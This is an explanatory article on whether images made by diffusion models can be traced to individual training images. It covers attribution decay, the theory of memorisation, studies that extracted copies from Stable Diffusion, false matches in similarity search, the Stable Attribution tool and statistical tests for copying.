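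The figure of 7 is also an average of logarithms, which gives less weight to the few images with unusually large radii, the ones most likely to end up in a dispute. The extrapolation makes it reasonable to expect a small average radius in a commercial model, but it gives a poor estimate of that average and can't show that any particular image has a small radius.

### The limits of the study

Dai and Gifford tested no commercial models, only modest ones of their own. The preprint lists fifteen graphics cards for all the experiments, and the images were at most 256 pixels square. According to MIT, it is still unknown whether language models show the same decay.

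The removal test also takes out only one unit at a time. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) tested the effect of removing many images together, on CelebA and on CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10. For each generated image, the researchers removed the 1,000 training images that their method ranked as most influential, retrained the model and regenerated the image from the same seed. The new images were significantly distorted. This is consistent with attribution decay, because an image can depend heavily on a thousand training images together even if removing any one of them would barely change it.

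Researchers judge most attribution methods by large removals like this one. This is why, according to Dai and Gifford, researchers keep reporting progress on a task that the two consider close to hopeless. Dai and Gifford accept that tracing an image to a large group of sources may still work, but they doubt that better methods will ever single out one image, person or artist.

The difference between removing one work and removing many also matters for people who object to training. Dai told Yavuz that the model wouldn't exist if every artist joined a class action and withdrew their work, even though removing any one artist's work might change nothing.

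Finally, radii differ from one generated image to the next, so the averages describe only how a model usually behaves. A model trained on a very large set can still occasionally produce a near-copy of a training image. A small average radius makes it less likely that a given image has a single source, but finding out whether it does requires testing that image.

### How the press reported it

Gizmodo's headline for *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* called such proof "impossible". The article described the images as completely unattributable and said that a work could be removed from the training set without changing the output, even if the output looked exactly like that work. MIT News repeated "impossible" in its summary.

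The results support the word "often" in the study's title. The only images that no removal changed at all were 14 black-and-white digits. For the others, Dai and Gifford measured how much each image changed and found that the change was usually small when the training set was large. They did not show that a near-copy of a painting would survive the painting's removal. Their closest evidence came from handwritten digits, which resemble one another anyway.

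Dai and Gifford also make the journalists' stronger claim in their discussion, where they call attribution "practically impossible on contemporary generative diffusion models". Those models are thousands of times larger than theirs, so the claim relies on the extrapolation rather than on a measurement.

Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) was more careful, and said that most images from models trained on large datasets can't be traced. But it added that the output might still resemble a Picasso even if all of Picasso's work were removed. A *Fast Company* article, summarised in MIT News' *Does generative AI actually copy artists?*, credited the researchers with discovering that models can replicate an artist's style without the artist's work. Dai and Gifford didn't test either claim. They measured whether a generated image stayed the same after a removal, and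 most of those images didn't imitate any particular artist.

Writing on Kaptur, a site about visual technology, the photography executive Paul Melcher objected to this kind of coverage for the same reason Dai gave in the Hockney case, that a recognisable painting can only come from traces of it left in the training data. But Melcher goes too far when he writes that the 1,282 retrained models confirm that ablation "gives the same answer as retraining". They show only that the radius falls with either method.

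## Why single training images stop mattering

The counterfactual radius falls even though the training procedure rewards memorisation. A network that did its training task perfectly would only produce copies of training images. Real networks do the task imperfectly and learn a smoother function, which depends on the kind of pictures in the training set and hardly at all on the particular pictures.

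### What a perfectly trained network would do

Estimating the noise in a picture amounts to estimating the clean picture underneath. If the training images are the only clean pictures that exist, the best possible estimate is a weighted average of them:

$$\hat x_0(x_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,x^{(i)},\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp\!\left(-\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)}\|^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(j)}\|^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}$$

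Here $x^{(i)}$ is training image $i$, and its weight $w_i$ is the probability that the noisy picture $x_t$ started out as that image.

Under heavy noise, many training images are plausible starting points, so the weight is spread across them and the estimate is a blurry average. As the noise decreases, one weight comes to dominate. If the noise variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$ has fallen to 0.01 and the squared distance to the closest training image is 1 less than to the second closest, the closest image's weight is larger by a factor of $e^{50}$, about $5\times10^{21}$. From then on, generation moves directly toward that image and ends on it.

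Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that this outcome is unavoidable for the exact solution unless the number of training images grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. Even a 32×32 greyscale image has 1,024 pixel values.

A model that learned the exact solution would be easy to trace. Removing the training image that an output copied would make the output a copy of a different image, while removing any other image would usually change nothing. Attribution decay therefore depends on how far real networks are from the exact solution.

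### Two models with no images in common

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained pairs of networks on face photographs from CelebA. The two networks in each pair learned from $N$ photographs each, with none in common, and $N$ ranged from 1 to 100,000. The researchers then gave both networks the same starting noise.

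With up to 100 photographs, each network produced near-copies of its own training images, so the two networks' outputs were unrelated. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled particular training photographs but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled photographs in either set.

A removal test takes one photograph out of 100,000. Here the researchers in effect replaced all 100,000, and the generated face hardly changed. It can only have come from the general statistics of celebrity photographs, which the two training sets shared.

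The training set as a whole still mattered, since both halves came from the same collection and a network trained on paintings would have made different images. The experiment is also better evidence that single photographs stop mattering than that single people do. The researchers filtered out duplicates, but CelebA has about 20 photographs of each celebrity, so many of the same people probably appeared in both halves.

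In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) found the same agreement between networks trained on disjoint data. They tested the U-Net (the convolutional network used in most of the experiments here) and the newer diffusion transformer, both early in training.

### Why training stops before copying starts

The simplest explanation is that models take longer to memorise larger training sets. Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces and checked the outputs for copies throughout training. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

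Image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training photographs. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per photograph. A network trained on 1,000 photographs therefore starts to copy at about step 300,000, and one trained on 32,768 at about step 10 million. By the same arithmetic, a network trained on fewer than about 330 photographs starts to copy before image quality peaks.

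The delay occurs because the function the network has to learn is very jagged when little noise is left, as the weighted average in the exact solution then jumps abruptly from one training image to the next. Neural networks learn smooth functions before fine detail, so for a long time the network's estimate is a smooth approximation of the exact solution, close to what an unlimited supply of photographs would give.

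Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed copying in proportion to their size, even when all the networks had seen each picture equally often. They ensured this by using every training image at every step. Networks with small training sets therefore don't copy sooner only because they see each picture more often.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, using training sets of 2,048 to 16,384 images and networks of 3 million to 201 million weights. When they divided training time by the number of images, the curves for different training sets lined up until copying began, as the theory predicts. They call the question of why large diffusion models don't memorise "largely resolved", because copying would take longer than any reasonable training budget allows. They also say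 it isn't entirely clear whether all their findings hold for larger models and datasets.

Beyond some number of images, a network also has too few parameters to represent the jagged function, and no amount of further training will make it memorise. Larger networks have a higher threshold and start copying sooner. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, doubling the network's width roughly halved both the training time needed to produce good images and the time before copying began. When companies enlarge their networks along with their data, the larger network therefore makes copying more likely while the extra data makes it less likely.

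### What the network's design adds

A network's architecture also limits what it can easily learn. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their networks remove noise by keeping patterns that follow the outlines in a picture and suppressing the rest. The networks partly did this even on artificial images where it was the wrong strategy, so the tendency comes from the architecture and not only from the photographs.

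Kamb and Ganguli proposed a more specific limit in an earlier paper, which their work with Hunt extends. Convolutional networks compute each pixel mostly from its surroundings, so Kamb and Ganguli applied the weighted average above to each pixel separately, using only the patch of the noisy picture around it. Different pixels can then come from different training images, so the finished picture need not match any one of them.

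This formula uses only the training images and the patch sizes, with no trained network. Yet it predicted the individual outputs of small convolutional networks with a median $r^2$ of about 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Hunt and colleagues got values of about 0.85 to 0.93 for U-Nets and transformers after 10 to 30 passes through the data. The match slowly weakened with further training, so the formula describes networks better early in training than at the end.

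The formula also gives an exact condition for copying, which depends on *mutual information*, a measure of how much seeing one thing narrows down another on average. The unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If a patch carries $I$ nats of information about the picture it came from, the model memorises when

$$I>\ln N$$

and makes new images otherwise. Below the threshold, Hunt and colleagues show that the spread of the weights, measured as entropy, is $\ln N-I$. The number of training images that effectively share the weight is therefore about $N e^{-I}$.

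For example, suppose a patch carries 7 nats of information. With 1,000 training images, $\ln N$ is 6.9, so the patch singles out one image and the model copies it. With 10,000 images, about 9 share the weight. With 100,000, about 91 share it, and each supplies around 1% of the pixel's value, so removing one barely changes the pixel.

This example keeps the patch the same size as the data grows. In Hunt and colleagues' theory, the best patch size for removing noise grows slowly with the training set and stays close to the point where copying begins. A larger patch carries more information and leaves fewer images sharing the weight, so the real dilution is probably weaker than in this example.

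### How much an image reveals about its training set

Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, measured the change from copying to generalising with a single quantity, *model information*. Suppose many models each learn from their own random sample of the same collection. Someone picks one of the models, generates an image and shows it to you. Model information is how much the image tells you, on average, about which model made it:

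$$I_{\mathrm m}=I(\Phi;\hat X)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the randomly chosen model and $\hat X$ is its output. If the models copy their training images, the output comes from one model's training set and identifies that model, whereas if they generalise, any of them could have produced it.

Mutual information is usually very hard to calculate for images. Pai and colleagues proved that this mutual information equals the disagreement between one model's estimates and the average estimate of all the models, added up over all noise levels. The average gives more weight to models that are more likely to have produced the picture. Four models for each setting were enough, two to form the average and two to compare with it.

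One study trained networks of four sizes on sets of 10 to 100,000 images, each shrunk to 64 pixels square, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each network size, it fitted a *critical training-set size*, the number of training images at which the network stops memorising a typical part of the data.

| Network parameters | Critical training-set size | Model information while copying (nats) | Model information when all models train on all of ImageNet (nats) |
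|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 million | 350 | about 94,000 | 330 |
| 20 million | 511 | about 81,000 | 266 |
| 44 million | 673 | about 72,000 | 226 |
| 83 million | 836 | about 66,000 | 218 |

With ten training images, 84% to 89% of outputs were copies. When the training set was about a quarter of the critical size, half were copies, and just above the critical size the researchers found none. The images at that size were new but blurry, and their quality was worse than when the models were still copying. Quality improved again as the training set grew further.

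Above the critical size, model information fell towards the value in the last column, and the gap shrank almost exactly as $1/N$. To test this pattern, Pai and colleagues used only the three smaller networks to predict that the largest would have 235 nats of model information when trained on 250,000 photographs. The measured value was 221, and none of the images checked was a copy.

The critical size grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.35. If that continued, increasing the network from 83 million parameters to 8 billion, about a hundredfold, would raise the critical size only about fivefold, from 836 images to about 4,000. That is still tiny compared with a commercial training set. This is some evidence that larger networks would not undo attribution decay, but it extrapolates a hundredfold from measurements that covered only a twelvefold range of network sizes.

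Pai and colleagues checked 256 outputs from each model, so they would almost certainly have missed copying that happens once in a million outputs, as researchers have seen in deployed models.

### The information left for one image

Pai and colleagues derived the $1/N$ decay from a model simple enough to solve by hand. Its "images" are lists of $d$ independent numbers that each follow a bell curve. From $N$ examples, the model estimates only the covariance, a $d$-by-$d$ table of how much each number varies and how closely each pair varies together. It then generates new lists from that estimate.

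If $N$ is smaller than $d$, the estimated table has gaps. Every generated list then lies within the limited space that the training examples span, and so gives the training set away. (This is the model's counterpart of memorisation, although it never copies a single example.) Once $N$ is well above $d$, model information is approximately

$$I_{\mathrm m}\approx\frac{d^2}{4N}$$

The table has $d^2$ entries, each with an average squared error of about $1/N$. For small errors, the information is about a quarter of the total squared error.

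For $d=100$ and 1,000 training examples, the formula gives $10{,}000/4{,}000=2.5$ nats. Since $e^{2.5}$ is about 12, seeing one output narrows down the possible training sets by a factor of about 12. With 100,000 examples, the formula gives 0.025 nats, a factor of 1.025, so one output gives almost no information about which examples the model learned from.

That is the information about the whole training set. The amount about any one image is much smaller. For training images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ drawn independently, the chain rule for mutual information gives

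$$I(x_1,\dots,x_N;\hat X)=\sum_{i=1}^N I(x_i;\hat X\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^N I(x_i;\hat X)$$

The inequality holds because the other images are independent of $x_i$, so knowing some of them can't reduce how much the output reveals about $x_i$. The average information about a single image is therefore at most the total divided by $N$.

In the example, the average is at most 0.0025 nats per image with 1,000 training images and at most 0.00000025 with 100,000. Increasing the data a hundredfold lowers this limit ten-thousandfold, because the total information falls and is averaged over more images.

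Applying this to real networks takes one more step, because two models trained on the same data still differ a little. Pai and colleagues separate the two sources of difference:

$$I(\Phi;\hat X)=I(\mathcal D;\hat X)+I(\Phi;\hat X\mid\mathcal D)$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the training set. The first term is the information about the data, and the second comes from random variation between training runs. When every model trains on all of ImageNet, the first term is zero, so the last column of the table shows only the second term plus some error in the estimate. For the largest network, the measured total was 240 nats with 100,000 photographs and 218 with all of ImageNet. That leaves about 22 nats for the data, or 0.0002 nats per photograph on average. Even if all 240 nats came from the data, the average would be only 0.0024 nats.

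As with the counterfactual radius, a few images can be very influential even when the average is low. It also matters whether the images are independent. If a collection contains ten copies of a picture, an output can contain the same information about each copy, and the ten amounts can add up to more than the total information the output contains about the collection.

Model information also differs from the removal test because it concerns what someone can learn from the output alone, while the removal test holds the noise fixed. In principle, removing a training image could greatly change the output for that noise, even if nobody could tell from the output alone that the image had been in the training set. The $1/N$ decay therefore explains why the source of a typical image can't be identified from the picture, but it doesn't prove that the picture's counterfactual radius is small.

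### Features stored many times over

Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because the features a model needs are "distributively and redundantly encoded" across its training set. For example, if thousands of portraits show dark hair lit from the left, a model trained without one of them can learn the same feature from the others. In a small training set, a feature may appear in only one or two images, so removing an image can remove the feature.

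This fits the disjoint-data experiment, in which either set of 100,000 photographs could replace the other because each contained all the information about celebrity faces that the network needed.

Redundancy is only part of the explanation, though. Marion and Wu trained a network on 2,048 pictures and found that it made new images earlier in training and near-copies of training images later, even though the data, and therefore its redundancy, stayed the same. Redundancy lets a network learn from many pictures at once, but whether it does so or memorises them depends on training time and capacity.

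This weakens Dai and Gifford's inference that attribution should also decay in other kinds of model because redundancy is a property of the dataset. They may be right, but how a model learns also affects the result, so each kind of model needs its own test.

One consequence of the conjecture, Dai and Gifford suggest, is that removing duplicates from a training set may make outputs easier to trace, even though researchers generally think it reduces memorisation. After deduplication the model is less likely to reproduce a widely copied picture, but any influence the picture still has must come from a single file, so deleting that file should remove it.

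Dai and Gifford didn't test this. The effect would probably be largest for widely copied pictures, because deduplication removes repeated files but not shared features such as hair and lighting.

### When ten copies count as ten units

Duplicates also show why an image may be responsible for an output even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose a training set contains ten copies of a painting, each treated as a separate unit, and the model generates a near-copy of it. Removing any one of the ten changes nothing, so the output is unattributable by Dai and Gifford's definition, yet removing all ten may produce a completely different picture.

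Philosophers call this problem *overdetermination*. In a standard example, two stones hit a window at the same moment, and either would have broken it alone. The window would still have broken without one of the stones, so if a cause must make a difference, neither throw was a cause, even though the stones clearly broke the window.

David Lewis, whose account Dai and Gifford cite for their definition, avoided this mistake. In his 1973 paper, an event is a cause if the effect depends on it, but it can also be a cause without such dependence. He set aside symmetrical cases like the two stones because he had no firm intuitions about them. His account therefore supports concluding that a painting was a cause when removing it changes the image, but not that it wasn't a cause when removing it changes nothing. Dai and Gifford draw the second conclusion when they take a small radius to indicate "causal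 independence" from any single unit.

Some later theories of causation deal with overdetermination by asking whether a factor would make a difference if some of the other factors were also missing. Each of the ten copies of the painting passes this test, because it makes a difference once the other nine are gone. But a training set of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion pairs and more than $10^{40}$ groups of ten, so nobody can try removing them all, and whoever runs the test has to find the copies first.

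A diffusion ensemble doesn't help with copies of an image unless someone groups them before training. Each unit trains half of the components, so if ten copies are separate units, the chance that a given component has seen none of them is about 1 in 1,024. With 22 components, switching off every one that saw a copy would almost certainly leave none to generate an image.

Dai and Gifford reply that they claim only that outputs can't be traced to a *single* unit. Their definition also lets all ten copies count as one unit.

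That answer defends the experiments, which did measure what happens when one unit is missing, but it doesn't justify saying a unit played no part. Ten copies can be jointly responsible for an output even though no single copy was necessary, just as the two throws together broke the window.

The objection doesn't undermine attribution decay in general either, because a generated image can survive the removal of training images for two different reasons. A reproduced painting survives because a few other files contain the same painting. An ordinary generated face survives because the network learns the same things from a huge number of different photographs. In the disjoint-data experiment, even training on a completely new set of photographs gave nearly the same face.

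Removing larger groups of training images can distinguish these cases. If removing ten near-duplicates changes the generated image completely, while removing ten random images has no effect, the generated image depends on one work that the training set contained ten times. If the generated image changes only after thousands of assorted images are removed, no single work was its source.

Comparing models trained on disjoint data is a less reliable test for copying when the data comes from the web. Each half of a web collection would probably contain many copies of the *Mona Lisa*, so two models trained on separate halves could both reproduce it from the same noise. The matching outputs would look like evidence that neither model had copied anything.

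## Searching for similar training images: real copies and false matches

To remove every version of a painting from a training set, you first have to find them. The usual way is to search the set for pictures that resemble the generated one. This is also the most common way to trace an AI image, because it needs no retraining and no access to the model. The search takes four steps.

1. A network turns every training image into a *feature vector*, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that describes the picture.
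2. The same network turns the generated image into a vector.
3. A program compares that vector with all the stored ones, usually by the angle between them.
4. The program returns the training image with the best score, or the best few.

The choice of network determines which pictures count as similar. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, gives two pictures of the same subject a high similarity score. Copy detectors such as SSCD are better at recognising one particular picture after small edits. In the version that Dai and Gifford tested in 2026, the search returns the unit that contains the closest image, so the result can be an artist or a person as well as a file.

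### When the nearest image is the source

The search gives the right answer when the model has copied a training image. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained small diffusion models on different numbers of CIFAR-10 photographs and generated 500 images with each model. They counted an output as a copy if its distance from a training photograph was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real photographs.

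| Training photographs | Copies among 500 outputs | Different photographs copied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

For the smallest model, the nearest photograph would almost always be the source. For the model trained on 1,000 photographs, the same search would still return 500 matches, but only two would be copies.

Training that model for 300,000 steps instead of 100,000 raised the number of copies from 2 to 24. This fits Bonnaire and colleagues' estimate that a network trained on 1,000 photographs starts to copy at about step 300,000.

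### Copies from Stable Diffusion

Large models copy too, but much less often. The best-known evidence comes from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), which looked for copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4. By the researchers' count, the model had trained on 160 million images, too many to test one by one, so they focused on images that appeared in the training set more than once. They found these duplicates by comparing each image's CLIP vector, which has 512 numbers, instead of its 786,432 pixel values.

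"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. Different noise normally produces different images, so the paper flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 outputs were nearly identical. Ordinary pixel distance grouped too many unrelated images that shared a grey background, so the paper divided each image into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles.

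They compared the outputs with the training images only after flagging them. They found 107 copies, 94 within a strict pixel distance and another 13 by eye. One was a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, which the model reproduced almost exactly when given only her name. Recognisable people were the main subject of 58% of the copied pictures, and 35% had an explicit copyright notice restricting their use.

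Most of the copied pictures appeared at least 100 times in the training set, but this figure overstates the importance of duplication because the search covered only duplicated pictures. Still, when Carlini and colleagues tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures in the set, they got no copies. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) offers a theoretical reason, which is that a model tends to memorise duplicated data and generalise from the rest.

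A model can still copy a training picture that has no duplicates. Carlini and colleagues also tested Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Stable Diffusion. It copied 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures they tried, and 3 of 500 unusual pictures that had no duplicates.

Removing duplicate images before training reduces copying. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, reports that removing duplicates cut the number of probable copies fivefold in small models trained as a test.

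### What "one in a million" means

Citing this work, Dai and Gifford put the rate of near-identical copies at around one in a million. The experiment found 107 copied pictures in 175 million outputs, or about 0.6 per million.

That figure counts each copied picture once, but each came from a group of at least ten near-identical outputs. The run therefore probably produced more than a thousand copies, about one in every 160,000 outputs. However, Carlini and colleagues chose the captions most likely to cause copying, so the rate for ordinary prompts could be much lower.

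The copying rate also varies widely between prompts. Most of the 350,000 captions produced no copy that the researchers could detect. For those that did, at least 2% of the outputs were copies. In a dispute over one image, the rate for its prompt matters far more than the average. Anyone who can run the model can estimate that rate by generating a few hundred images from the prompt with different seeds.

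Such copies stay traceable however large the training set is. A copy shares accidental details with its source, such as the crop, the folds of a sleeve or the clutter in the background. No unrelated image shares all of these details, so the source is much closer to the output than any other training image. Removing every version of the source from the training set should also change the output, but testing this on Stable Diffusion would require retraining it.

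### Copies of part of a picture

Many copies reproduce only part of a picture. Online shops often reuse one photograph of a T-shirt or a rug to show hundreds of designs, and a model trained on those pictures can memorise the photograph while inventing the design. Researchers call this *template memorisation*.

Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni looked for memorized templates in Stable Diffusion 1.4 without using the training set (*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, 2025). They collected 108 product phrases from shopping sites, added simple descriptions such as "floral" or "blue", and generated 11,400 images. They identified 67 templates in the outputs, about one for every 170 images. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person.

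This rate is far higher than one in a million because it includes partial copies and comes mainly from prompts for products. The result also shows that users can get copies without asking for them. Yarkoni and colleagues found one such prompt, "Walter White wall mural", in a database of real users' prompts.

A search that scores whole pictures can miss these copies, because the new design lowers the score. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) separate the main subject from the background and compare each with the training image. They also generated 20 images from each of 500 prompts known to cause copying, and found that the outputs from a single prompt matched up to 17 different training images.

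Majhi and Bagchi had the same problem with Stable Diffusion 2. They first tested whether each prompt reproduced the training image paired with its caption, and confirmed no cases. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs copied some image on their list. When they tested for shared templates instead, they detected copying for 189 of 197 prompts. Checking outputs only against the image paired with the caption can therefore miss copying of other images.

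### What researchers have found in newer models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. Di and colleagues used it because no collections of known copies existed for newer models. A year later, *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) still found few known copies for SDXL, a larger successor. To study copying in SDXL, the team had to induce it by training the model further on 51 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was known to copy.

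The evidence for commercial models is mostly scattered examples. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses ten pictures that Midjourney's version 6 appears to have memorised. In 2024, according to Science News Explores' *Does AI steal art or help create it?*, two researchers typed the word "screencap" into Midjourney and got Spider-Man, Elsa from *Frozen* and other film and game characters. The prompt no longer has this effect. A recognisable Elsa isn't necessarily a copy of any one frame. Thousands of pictures show her, so a search might find many close matches without any being the source.

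Newer designs can also copy heavily. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) studied generators that build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. When given the beginning of a training picture to continue, one of these models, VAR-d30, produced near-identical copies of 698 training images. This attack needs part of the original, so it measures what the model has stored, not how often users would see copies.

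The lack of known copies in recent diffusion models is weak evidence that they don't copy. Deduplication has probably reduced copying, but copies have also become harder for outsiders to find, because they can't search the training images without a list of them. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) points out that Stability AI named the LAION collections as the source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but described the training data of version 3.5 only as "a wide variety of data".

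### The nearest image when there is no copy

The search that found the Jones painting had no way to answer that no training image was the source.

A strict similarity cut-off still lets false matches through. Carlini and colleagues generated about a million images from small models trained on CIFAR-10 and searched them for copies of training images. When they accepted only very close matches, nearly all of them were pictures of blue skies or green landscapes, which are so plain that any two look alike.

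One generated image of a sky was a false match, although it was only 0.06 from its nearest training photograph. Many other skies in the training set were about as close. A true copy was slightly further from its source, at 0.07, but almost every other training photograph was more than 0.2 away from it.

Carlini and colleagues therefore judged each distance against the distances to other training images:

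$$\text{relative distance}=\frac{d_1}{0.5\times\text{average distance to the 50 nearest training images}}$$

Here $d_1$ is the distance to the nearest training image, and the relative distance divides it by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. If that average is 0.2 for the copy, its relative distance is $0.07/0.1=0.7$. If it is 0.06 for the sky, its relative distance is $0.06/0.03=2$. The copy now ranks as the closer match, as it should. This measure identified 1,280 copied training images, 2.5% of CIFAR-10.

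False matches become more convincing as the training set grows, because a larger set contains more accidental lookalikes. The best match tends to look better even as each image's influence shrinks. In 2024, Dai and Gifford tested whether the closest matches were influential. They found the training image nearest to each output, then ranked all the sources by how much removing each one changed the output. With small training sets, the nearest image's source usually ranked near the top. As the sets grew, its rank became closer to random.

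Prompts cause another kind of false match. Majhi and Bagchi generated an image from the caption of each of 2,365 pictures that Stable Diffusion had been trained on but had not memorised. They then tested whether each image was unusually similar to its caption's own picture compared with random pictures. The test wrongly reported copying in 596 cases. A caption describes its picture, so an image made from the caption will resemble that picture more than it resembles a random one, even if the model has copied nothing.

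### The false attribution rate

Dai and Gifford use the following test to measure the *false attribution rate*, which is how often a search identifies a training image as a source when the model didn't need it.

1. Generate an image and find the nearest training image. Suppose it is by painter X.
2. Remove all of X's work from the model by ablation, and regenerate the image from the same noise.
3. Search the original training set again, with X's work still in it. If the nearest image is still by X, the attribution was false, because the model that made the new image had learned nothing from X.
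4. Repeat this for many generated images. The share for which the search names the same source again is $p_1$.
5. Start again, but remove a randomly chosen source instead of the one that the search named. The share of matches that stay the same is $p_2$.

Step 5 is necessary because removing anything disturbs the picture a little, and a small disturbance can change which training image is nearest. A false attribution could therefore look correct by accident. The named source survives its own removal only if the attribution was false *and* no accident changed the match. If these two events are roughly independent,

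$$p_1\approx P(\text{false})\times p_2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{false attribution rate}=\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

Suppose the search returns the same source again for 60 of 100 images after that source is removed, and for 80 of 100 after a random source is removed instead. The false attribution rate is then $0.60/0.80=0.75$, so about three in four attributions are false. Dai and Gifford cap this rate at 1.

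The random removals in step 5 also switch off part of the ensemble, so the false attribution rate accounts for this side effect of ablation, while the counterfactual radius does not.

The assumption of independence is less secure, because a chance match among many nearly equal candidates may be easier to disturb than a match with a true copy. If so, accidents are more common among false attributions than $p_2$ implies, and the formula underestimates the rate.

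Duplicates raise the measured rate of false attributions. If a model copies a painting that the training set lists under two different artists, removing one artist from the set doesn't stop the model from copying it. The test then counts the attribution to that artist as false because the model didn't need that source, even though the search found the right painting.

Dai and Gifford calculated the rate for 24 ensembles, using 100 generated images from each, and found that it was higher for ensembles trained on more data, whether the search used pixel distance or OpenCLIP. But the ensembles were trained on seven image collections, so some of the rise could come from differences in the kind of picture.

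They therefore trained two further series of 62 ensembles, one on subsets of MNIST digits and the other on subsets of Fashion-MNIST clothing, and used 1,024 generated images for each ensemble. In both series, the rate rose almost without interruption as the training set grew. It rose at different speeds in the two series, so no single training set size marks the point where searching stops working.

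The search results alone aren't enough to identify false matches. The search gave a title and a painter for both the Campin match, from the model trained on 1,336 artworks, and the Jones match, from the model trained on 50,000. Only removing the painters' works showed that the Jones match was wrong.

### Stable Attribution

In February 2023 the software company Chroma launched Stable Attribution, a website that offered to find the human-made pictures behind any image from Stable Diffusion. Chroma claimed in *Anton Teaches Packy AI Ep. 6* (2023), a description of an interview with its co-founder Anton Troynikov, that the tool could identify the training images "which most contributed to the generated image".

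The data-visualisation site FlowingData described the tool more precisely, as a search for the most similar images in Stable Diffusion's training data, which was public. The tool could not search DALL-E 2's training images because OpenAI had not released them.

Its developers argued that because a model learns by trying to recreate its training images from their captions, "the most influential images are the most visually similar ones". This would be right for a perfectly trained network, which only copies its training images. But when a real network has learned from enough images, the training image most similar to its output may have contributed no more than thousands of others.

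Users soon had doubts. For PC Gamer's *Put a name to the artwork behind AI art*, Jacob Ridley tried the tool on a generated picture of a giant computer walking through a forest. The suggested sources included a product banner and an image from a vocational school in Spain. *Stable Attribution*, a discussion thread on an Open Education Global forum, includes speculation that the tool was finding lookalikes rather than sources. The developers admitted that the first version wasn't perfect, and blamed noise in the training process and errors and redundancy in the data.

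Even a correct match often didn't identify the artist. Troynikov said in an interview, summarised in Science Times' *How Stable Attribution Creates AI-Generated Art, Determines Artist?* (2023), that the tool had only the images' web addresses, which often pointed to companies that host files for other sites. It relied on visitors to supply the creators' names. Troynikov hoped artists could one day be paid in proportion to their contribution to each image, which would have required the tool to measure contribution and not just resemblance.

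The site has since closed. Some later methods do not rely on resemblance. *ProMark* (Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues, 2024), for example, adds watermarks to the images before training.

### Matches with images the model never saw

Stable Attribution's creator also warned that it didn't work as intended on pictures not made by AI. A similarity search can't detect whether AI made a picture, so it would still find the nearest training images for a holiday photograph, and a user might mistake them for sources.

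The reverse mistake happens when the search covers pictures outside the training set. Suppose a model was trained on 160 million of the 5.85 billion pictures in LAION-5B. If a tool searches the whole collection, 97% of the candidates were not used in training, and any of them could be the closest match. A web search has the same problem. It can find the original of an obvious copy, but a picture that is merely similar may not have been in the training set.

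Majhi and Bagchi built a simple case in which a well-known statistical test for copying fails. They drew 200 training points and 200 other points at random from the same ten-dimensional bell curve. Their model never used the training points and generated its own from a narrower bell curve with the same centre. The test still gave a score of −9.8, which indicates copying because scores below about −2 count as significant.

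The generated points were close to the training points because they clustered in the middle, where real points are most common. Comparing the two groups revealed the mistake, because the generated points were equally close to the 200 other points.

### What to ask of a tracing tool

A match is easier to judge when the tool has also been tested on images known to be outside the training set. A simple check is to find the generated image's nearest training image and its nearest image in a comparable collection that the model never saw. If the outside image is about as close, the match is probably a coincidence. The medical-imaging study *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) makes this comparison for each generated image and ensures that no patient has images in both collections.

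Majhi and Bagchi turn this comparison into an exact test for a whole model. They count the outputs that are near-duplicates of training images, subtract the number that are near-duplicates of the outside images, and then shuffle the labels "training" and "outside" at random 199 times, recalculating the difference each time. If the model hasn't copied, the true labels should give a result much like the shuffled ones. The p-value is

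$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with a difference at least as large}}{1+199}$$

The test requires outside images comparable to the training images, ideally a random sample that the developer held out from the same collection before training.

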